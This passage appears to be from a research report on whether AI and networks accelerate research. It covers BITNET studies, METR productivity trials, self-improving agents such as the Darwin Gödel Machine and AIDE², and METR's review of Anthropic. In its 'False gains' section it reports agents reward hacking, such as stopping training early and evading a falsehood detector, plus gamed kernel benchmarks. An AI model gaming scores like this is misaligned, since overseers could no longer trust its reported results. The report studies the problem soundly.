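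The absolute effect was small, about one more collaborating pair a year for every 1,500 pairs of universities, because few pairs wrote papers together to begin with. Collaboration grew most between top universities and middle-ranked ones, where it more than doubled, and especially between those in the same area. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that email let researchers divide up the work. Researchers at a top university might run an experiment on expensive equipment and send the data to a colleague across town for analysis. Email therefore seems to have added to face-to-face meetings instead of replacing them.

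The study cannot show that BITNET increased the total amount of research. The seven journals published a fairly constant number of papers, so additional papers from one university could have displaced papers from others.

*ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* (Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger, 2022) compared university patents near campuses that had joined BITNET with those near campuses that would join later. Connected universities gained 0.3 patents a year per 100,000 local residents, about a third of their average after joining. A statistical method better suited to the many universities with few patents gave an increase of about 11%. Most of the gain came from new teams of inventors, and the extra patents were closely connected to scientific papers. Patents by company inventors, who could not use BITNET, showed no clear change.

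The average patent received 13% fewer citations after a university joined BITNET, so the additional inventions were probably less important than usual, but total citations still rose. Inventors at newly connected universities also cited more patents from other BITNET universities, which suggests that they were building on ideas that reached them through the network.

In *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns* (2010), Ding, Levin, Stephan and Winkler followed 3,114 life scientists at 314 US institutions over 25 years. Scientists published more and had more co-authors once BITNET was available on their campus, and the benefit was greater for women and for those outside elite universities. One plausible explanation is that the network gave these groups contacts that others already had. The study recorded whether a campus had a connection,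 but not who used it. Universities that joined early may also have been improving in other ways.

The First World War produced the opposite experiment when, after 1914, journals and letters stopped passing freely between the two sides. Allied scientists went on excluding their German and Austrian colleagues from international bodies until the mid-1920s. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) compared scientists whose fields had relied on leading research from abroad with those whose fields had relied on domestic research. Those who had depended on foreign research went on to publish fewer papers in top journals, produce less work that earned Nobel nominations, and introduce fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

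The loss was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%. This suggests that a connection is valuable mainly because it gives access to a small amount of excellent work. General disruption cannot easily explain the difference, because everyone in the comparison lived through the war. However, the war may have harmed some fields more for other reasons, such as their scientists being drawn into weapons research.

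All these studies measure a single rise or fall in research output. If BITNET raised patenting by 11%, output moved to a higher level, but its growth rate would keep rising only if connected researchers built a better network that raised output again, and this cycle repeated. None of the studies tested whether any of the extra papers and patents improved networks. MPC79 has that link but no control group, so the strength of the complete loop is still unknown.

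### How the value of a network grows

The argument for acceleration is stronger if networks become more valuable per user as they grow. Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of Ethernet, proposed that the value of a network with n users is proportional to n². A network of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 45 for 10 people and 4,950 for 100. Kurzweil's alternative, described earlier, was that value is proportional to n log n.

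In *Metcalfe's Law is Wrong* (2006), Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly assumed that a person's second most useful contact is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The value of the whole network to that person is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows roughly as log n, so the total value to all n people grows roughly as n log n.

If a network grows from 1,000 to 1,000,000 users, its value rises a millionfold under Metcalfe's rule but only 2,000-fold under the n log n rule.

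Suppose a network starts with 1,000 users and grows at a rate proportional to its value, initially 10% a year. The table shows its growth rate at larger sizes.

| Users | Value proportional to n | n log n | n² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 13% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 20% | 10,000% |

The network reaches a singularity under n². Growth also accelerates without limit under n log n, but the growth rate only doubles while the network becomes a thousand times as large. Diminishing returns with a β of just 0.1 would cancel that doubling, and even computer chips have a β of about 0.2. A network loop that follows n log n therefore probably accelerates only if other loops reinforce it.

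Cities are also networks of people, so they provide some data. Sandberg discusses a study by Bettencourt and colleagues (2007), who found that wealth and innovation increase faster than a city's population. For new patents in US cities the exponent was about 1.27, so a city with twice the population has about 2.4 times as many patents. That is well below n², but any exponent above 1 produces a singularity in the growth equation if resources are unlimited. Bettencourt and colleagues expected cities to run short of resources instead, and to need major innovations at ever shorter intervals to avoid collapse. Inventive people also move to large cities, so the exponent probably overstates the effect of size alone.

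Evidence from BITNET gives little support to the claim that a network's value grows with the square of its number of members. If that were true, universities that joined late should have gained far more than the first few members, because they connected to hundreds of others at once. Wernsdorf and colleagues instead found a larger effect for universities that joined by 1984 than for later ones, although the difference could be due to chance.

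### Coordination, attention and learning

Metcalfe's formula also describes how the work of coordination grows with the size of a team. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, pointed out in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that if everyone on a team of n people must coordinate with everyone else, there are n(n − 1)/2 relationships to maintain. Going from 10 people to 50 multiplies the workforce by 5 and the number of pairs by about 27. Brooks concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

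Good standards can remove most of those conversations. In MPC79, a student who followed the two pages of rules and used the common file format never had to speak to anyone at the factory or to the other designers whose work was on the same wafer. This is a reason to expect a feedback loop in which standards make larger networks useful and larger networks give people a reason to adopt standards. Conway observed that the file format spread because PARC would make chips only from files that used it.

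Readers' attention is harder to expand than the number of papers. In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Chu and Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 0.1% of papers received 1.5% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7% when it published about 100,000. Chu and Evans argue that readers who face too many papers fall back on well-known ones, which makes it harder for new ideas to displace old ones. The citation pattern is a correlation, and a mature field might settle on its classics even if it stayed small. But if they are right, a network that makes publishing easier could increase the number of papers while slowing the arrival of important new ideas.

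Researchers also need to learn more before they can contribute, which the economist Benjamin Jones calls the "burden of knowledge". In a 2009 study of US inventors, he found that each decade the age at first patent was rising by about 0.6 years and team size by about 17%. Inventors were training for longer, specialising more, and relying on others for what they did not know. Networks help specialists find one another, which is consistent with the rise in new teams after BITNET. But larger teams are harder to coordinate, as Brooks described, and networks do not shorten the years of study.

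### Ten thousand AI agents

Networks of AI agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, change some of these limits. A company can copy a trained model as many times as its computers allow, so a new agent does not need decades of education. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest…* (2026), its agents worked for less than four days. Leiphone's *OpenAI 攻克千禧难题* (2026) describes a cycle in which the agents built, corrected and checked an argument.

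The agents worked about 880,000 hours in total, or roughly a century. A single run doesn't show how the result depended on the number of agents, so this total doesn't imply that one agent would have needed a century or that 100,000 would have finished in nine hours.

The simplest reason for using many agents is that they can try different approaches. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the key idea, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% with 1,000 agents, 63% with 10,000, and 86% with 20,000. The chance rises almost in proportion to the number of agents at first, then much more slowly. Copies of the same model also tend to have similar ideas and make similar mistakes, so each extra copy probably helps less than it would if the agents were independent.

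Kim and colleagues tested teams of agents more systematically in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, published in December 2025. They compared single agents with teams in 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. On a financial analysis task that agents could split into separate parts, teams with a central coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Agents that worked without checking one another let far more errors through than those with a coordinator.

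These were small teams of 2025 models, so the percentages are a poor guide to how 10,000 agents would perform in late 2026. The difference between the tasks is more likely to last, because agents cannot work in parallel on steps that have to happen in order. Mathematics suits large teams unusually well because agents can explore many arguments at once, and a proof checker can reject the wrong ones without the agents having to discuss them. Research that needs a slow experiment to test each idea would gain less from large teams.

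It is also unclear how much the agents relied on work by human researchers. In Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents' 88 hours did not include finding the starting idea.

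Human readers are another bottleneck, just as human review can delay code written by AI. Landymore (2026), in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved One of the…*, reports that mathematicians found the proof nearly incomprehensible and were still working through it two weeks after its publication. The computer check showed that the proof was correct, but mathematicians need to understand its ideas before they can use them elsewhere. Other AI agents might be able to build on the proof sooner, in which case human reading speed would matter much less to the loop.

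## Controlled tests of AI systems that improve software and AI

Controlled tests can supply the comparison that case histories like Jalapeño's lack. Researchers can measure how much AI speeds up the human part of a feedback loop by having people do similar work with and without AI. They can also let an AI system rewrite part of itself while keeping the tasks, budget and underlying model the same, so any real gain must come from the rewriting. They can then check whether the new version is also better at producing the next one.

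### A trial with experienced programmers

In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomized trial with 16 programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task.

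METR paid the developers $150 an hour and had them record their screens. The developers defined each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, so they could not make AI look productive by writing longer code or splitting one job into three. Studies that count lines of code are open to this kind of distortion.

| | Change in working time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
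| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the programmers | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

AI slowed the programmers down, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects and how well the programmers already knew them. The programmers needed unusually little help, and they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI in late 2026. The gap of about 40 percentage points between what the programmers believed and what METR measured matters more, because most other estimates of AI's effect on research rely on people's own impressions.

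### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had shortened tasks by 18% for the returning programmers (interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new ones (15% shorter to 9% longer). Both intervals include zero change. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

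METR considers its figures unreliable and probably too low. More programmers now refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Some participants worked on something else while an AI agent was running and could not say how long each task had taken. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour.

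Suppose a programmer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them but doesn't affect the rest. AI then saves 25% of her time. The trial measures a saving of 17% if she withholds half of the tasks that AI would speed up, and zero if she withholds all of them. The better AI gets, the fewer people will agree to work without it, so this bias grows as the answer becomes more important. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, and experiments in which everyone does the same fixed tasks.

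Surveys avoid this problem but again rely on people's impressions. A METR (2026) survey published in May covered 349 programmers, researchers, founders and other technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ because AI makes some tasks so quick that people do them even when they hardly matter. For example, a researcher might take an hour to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken a week by hand, even though it may not be worth a week's work.

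Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR inspected public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Respondents also thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown, although the two groups did different kinds of work.

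Researchers use such reports to estimate how strong the feedback loop is. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration can sustain itself only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate from AI engineers' reported gains that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think this figure has been rising. If engineers overestimate their gains as METR's programmers did, the true figure is lower.

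### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Tests without people are easier to control. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber once proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove mathematically that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. Their system starts with one coding agent, consisting of an AI model and a simple scaffold, and repeats five steps:

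1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent reads the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature for its scaffold.
3. It rewrites its own code to add the feature.
4. The system scores the new version on a set of programming tasks.
5. If the new version runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

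The last rule keeps unpromising versions available, because a mediocre version sometimes leads to an excellent one. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another test. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and ways to handle long inputs, while the AI model inside them stayed the same.

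Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at improving itself, since rewriting its scaffold is a programming task. They tested this with a control in which the original agent, rather than its improved successors, wrote all the changes. That version reached only 39.0% on SWE-bench, according to the Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (*AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, 2026). Of the 30 points the full system gained, 19 therefore did not require a better improver, but the other 11 apparently did. This is evidence that the improved agents were better at making the next improvement, but not that progress accelerated.

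Later systems test the assumption more directly. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search with a measure called metaproductivity, which is based on the performance of an agent's descendants as well as its own score. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people also set fixed rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Newer designs such as Hyperagents make the procedure for producing changes editable too, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

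### Eight days of AIDE²

In July 2026, the start-up Weco released AIDE², which applies the same idea to AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code, such as a program that trains an AI model. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's scaffold, tests the new version on a range of research tasks, and keeps it if it beats the best so far. Every version gets the same budget, so none can win by using more resources. The scores used to choose between versions come from data that the research agent never sees.

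The system ran for eight days without human help, tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The research agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final version chose among five general strategies instead of always refining its best attempt. It also stopped rereading the full history of its work, which made its typical inputs up to about 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for experiments. It matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks not used in the selection, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks.

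But the engineers' agent ran the outer loop for all of those eight days, and the improved agent did none of the improving. The run therefore resembles the control version of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its gains show that an AI system can improve a research agent, but not that the loop strengthens itself.

Weco tested that separately in what it calls an ignition test. The best agent from the first 50 steps ran the outer loop in three runs, and the engineers' agent ran it in another three. All six runs started from the same research agent. The average final scores were almost identical, 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The improved agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the engineers' agent, which would be a substantial gain in speed if it is real. Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs each too few to tell whether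 it is, and more runs would have cost too much.

Chance has a large effect on such searches. Two further runs of the original procedure kept two and four rewrites, compared with seven in the earlier run. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 11-point advantage over its control could also be partly due to chance.

### How far agents get for their money

Neither experiment shows how its gains compare with what people could have achieved for the same cost. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure for this called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and human researchers make equal progress on a problem. The agent makes more progress than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

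METR tested AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. In two years, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated, partly from interviews, that this took about 1,650 hours of work, worth $250,000, and that each further 1% improvement costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. It then gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 to improve on a record from March 2026.

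Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR ran the programs again. The other four had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's were good enough to accept, and described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs".

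The dollar figures depend heavily on the cost of human progress. If people could achieve 1% for $1,000, the horizon for Claude Opus 4.8 would fall from $3,300 to $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400. The agents also ran many wasteful experiments, and the starting record already included some improvements made by AI, which left fewer easy ones to find. The Decoder notes that the study did not include newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5. For the models tested, it is still fairly clear that spending a further $5,000 on the same agent would have bought very little.

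The study's results for humans are more favourable to feedback loops. The labour needed for each 1% improvement hardly changed as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. This implies a β close to zero, though METR doubts this would hold over a wider range.

### Low-hanging apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why agents start fast and then stop. They compare an agent to a robot that picks apples more cheaply than a person but reaches only the lower part of the tree. If λ (lambda) is the share of apples within the robot's reach, then

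apples remaining = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H).

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are how quickly each finds apples. Agent spending appears only in the first term, so it doesn't help find the apples at the top.

Suppose the agent can reach half of the apples and finds those ten times as fast as a person (λ = 0.5, r_A = 1, r_H = 0.1).

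| Units of money spent | Picked by people alone | Picked by the agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 32% |
| 5 | 39% | 50% |
| 10 | 63% | 50% |
| 20 | 86% | 50% |

The two are equal at about 6.9 units, which is the agent's expenditure horizon. After that point, running a second copy of the agent would add almost nothing, although a second person would still help. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, argues that real agents behave much like this, because they usually either do a task for less than a person would cost or can't do it at all.

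Most growth models treat AI as a permanent increase in research speed. In the apple-picking model, each new generation of agents instead produces a jump, and progress then returns to the human rate until a better agent arrives. These jumps might be hard to see in practice because companies release new models often and people's discoveries create new openings for agents.

The model can also produce a feedback loop if the apples make the robot taller, as they would when agents improve AI itself. Suppose one extra centimetre of reach yields enough apples to make the next robot 1.2 centimetres taller than it would otherwise have been. The gains then grow with each generation, without human help. If each centimetre yields only 0.8, the gains shrink, and the first centimetre leads to a total of five. Cunningham and Shetty conclude that the outcome depends on how densely the apples grow just above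 the robot's current reach. A loop could therefore take off in one part of AI research and stall when it reaches a sparse patch. Nobody has measured this density, and Cunningham and Shetty call the self-improving version of their model a proof of concept.

### False gains

The programs by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 that failed on re-testing are examples of false gains, in which a system gets a better score without the improvement the score is supposed to represent. Chance alone can cause them. If an agent tries 100 useless changes and each measurement has a typical random error of 1%, the best-scoring change will appear to be about 2.5% better. In a self-improving system, this does lasting damage because later changes build on the lucky version.

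Another cause is that an agent adapting repeatedly to one set of tests can learn their peculiarities without getting better at anything else. The RRSI system is designed to prevent this by limiting how much each rewrite may change and removing changes that look tailored to the test. Huxiu reports gains of up to 6.0 percentage points on the tasks used for improvement and up to 4.3 on unfamiliar ones.

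Agents also exploit flaws in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. In METR's speedrun test, one agent's program stopped training as soon as a single measurement reached the target. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports that the Darwin Gödel Machine, when its goal was to reduce false statements, sometimes evaded the detector instead of making its answers more accurate.

Srikanth and colleagues checked for reward hacking in AIDE² by giving its agents a type of task that had not been used to select them. The agents had to speed up GPU kernels and could measure each one only in isolation. The researchers then ran the kernels in real training programs to see whether the gains held up. They classed 55% of the original agent's results as reward hacking, compared with 32% for the final agent and 39% for the engineers' agent. The drop is encouraging because nobody had selected the agents for avoiding reward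 hacking, but almost a third of the final agent's results were still false gains.

Sometimes the distinction is less clear. One of AIDE²'s scoring programs crashed on all of its test cases if any case failed, and the final agent included a small repair for this. The repair was legitimate, but it could raise the score without making the agent better at research. The outside benchmarks are therefore better evidence of the agent's ability than the rise from 0.703 to 0.778.

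### The cost of checking

Repeated measurements, hidden data and unfamiliar tasks catch many false gains, but they take a lot of computation. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measured how many tokens, the fragments of text that AI models read and write, self-improving agents used to improve themselves. In three elaborate systems, checking took 74.8%, 78.1% and 93.6% of the tokens used for self-improvement, or roughly half to three-fifths of all tokens used, including those for the tasks themselves. One system, EvoSkill, used 497 million tokens to re-test its old skills during a series of 89 tasks that took only 182 million to do.

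Zhang, Li and Wang compared these systems with an agent that kept a short page of notes about its failures and never tested whether the notes helped. The note-taking agent did as well or better in all four comparisons and used about two-thirds fewer tokens, partly because the series of tasks were short. In one series, a system called Meta-Harness used 578 million tokens to improve itself, then about 30 million fewer than the note-taking agent on the 89 tasks. If it stopped changing and kept that advantage, it would make up the 578 million tokens after about 1,700 tasks. It would therefore save tokens overall for a company that runs an agent millions of times, but not for someone with a few hundred tasks.

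More efficient methods may also reduce the expense. ELITE, a system from November 2026, reads the code of several candidate versions and combines their best features without scoring each one on the tasks. Huxiu reports that ELITE raised a coding agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% in the same comparison but took more than eight times as long.

The time and money needed to check results also affect which AI research tasks agents can take over first. In a June progress report, METR (2026) found that when progress is quick and inexpensive to verify, agents at AI companies complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks. They do much worse on other projects. A NanoGPT run takes less than two minutes, so an agent can test hundreds of ideas in a few days. Reliably testing some changes to how the largest models are trained can cost millions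 of dollars in computing.

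## Records from AI companies whose models do their research

AI companies routinely train the largest models, give them to their own researchers, and use what those researchers learn to build the next generation. Contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun imitate this process on a small scale. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of this work their models do, and METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data.

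### What the companies count

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives figures up to May 2026. Anthropic published newer ones in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development and in an October securities filing. OpenAI's figure comes from its July announcement of GPT-5.6, which Cunningham and colleagues quote. Merged code is code a company has accepted into its main codebase.

| Measure | Reported change | What it counts |
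|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of Anthropic's code | Low single digits before February 2025, over 80% in May 2026, over 90% in September | Who wrote the code |
| Code per Anthropic engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026, over 45 times in the third | Volume of code |
| Anthropic researchers' estimates of their own output | 4 times higher with Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | The impressions of 130 people |
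| Research and development led by Claude | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Who leads the work, as rated by Anthropic's own models |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute used to run AI coders | 100 times higher after six months | Computing spent |

None of these records measures how fast the models are improving, and the volume of code is an especially poor guide. Programmers often improve a program by making it shorter, and an AI model can add code very easily. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The amount of code then rose more than fivefold between the second and third quarters of 2026, but METR's study of the company found nothing close to a fivefold jump in progress.

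As in METR's survey, AI leads people to take on work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says it would not have done this work without AI, so the company did not gain four years of progress.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the eightfold figure is still informative. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and every idea needs a fixed amount of code, even instant coding would let the researcher get through only twice as many ideas and write only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means that people found uses for far more code per idea. Kwa calculates, under standard economic assumptions, that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's output.

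That result holds only if a line of code is worth as much as before. One person who replied to Kwa described a team that now tests more product ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as it used to. Some of Kwa's colleagues also disagree with his conclusion.

The share of research that Claude leads is a closer match for f, the growth models' variable for the share of research that AI does. But it does not measure speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with much of the other 74%, so the real gain could be larger.

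OpenAI's hundredfold rise shows that the company considers AI coders worth a growing share of a scarce resource. OpenAI did not give the starting share in that statement, but it cannot have been above 1%, since the final share would then exceed 100%. The share could have risen from 0.01% to 1%, or from 0.5% to 50%.

### Claude's results on research tasks

Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. As in the speedrun, people set the goal in advance and a computer can check each attempt quickly.

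In a more open-ended project, Claude agents studied how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The score was 0% if the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

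Judgement about what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed other models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's answer better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview's 64%.

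Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the person had gone wrong, so these percentages do not show that Claude has better judgement than the company's staff. The improvement between models is more informative because it is measured on the same kind of decision.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR reviewed the performance of released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. METR did not try the unreleased models itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which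 it used mostly for data analysis.

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that other assumptions about the spread of task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

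The unreleased models helped METR distinguish a lasting increase in the rate of progress from a one-time jump. METR dated each of them by when most Anthropic employees could use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Including the newer internal models makes a lasting increase look more likely.

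The choice of baseline is a more serious problem. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, which makes the later pace look faster. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the earlier scores were too low, the 1.9 figure overstates the acceleration.

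According to AP's (2026) summary of the finding, Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's conclusion is narrower and may not apply to more open-ended work, because most of its evidence concerns tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the increase. It thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest. By October 2026, METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, an estimate it calls subjective and very uncertain. If Anthropic's pace had doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's contribution. METR could not check the estimate against a comparison group because no group at Anthropic works without AI. The company's staff also disagreed about AI's share.

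METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough it was.

### The redactions and the risk reports

Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose where its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

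The redactions matter because the public benchmark analysis is consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR favours roughly a doubling, partly because of evidence that outsiders cannot check. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

METR had already criticised Anthropic's reporting in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions and counted one missing answer as negative. METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before automating all of it.

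In the public version of its next risk report, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative wording.

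The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

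On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on observations of current ones.

### Why people can work ten times faster while progress only doubles

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff reported that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as fast at their work in October 2026. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence. But Cotra, who works at METR and took no part in the assessment, argues that doubling overall progress would require a speedup of roughly this size.

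Her calculation has three steps:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms, and AI has sped up only the algorithms. If each used to provide half of the progress, the algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
2. Researchers need compute for experiments as well as time. If labour and compute matter equally, and compute grows no faster than before, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Getting two to three times the pace then takes four to nine times the labour.
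3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of this, Anthropic would need still more labour to keep up the new pace, perhaps ten times the original amount.

The agreement between 10 and 12 is weak confirmation, because the answer depends heavily on the second step. If labour contributed only a third of an experiment's result and compute two-thirds, tripling the pace would take 27 times the labour. But the calculation does explain why researchers could be right about their own speed and still see much slower gains in the models.

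### Testing whether the loop can sustain itself

A doubled pace does not show that progress would keep accelerating by itself. To turn the general condition for explosive growth into a test for AI software, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers.

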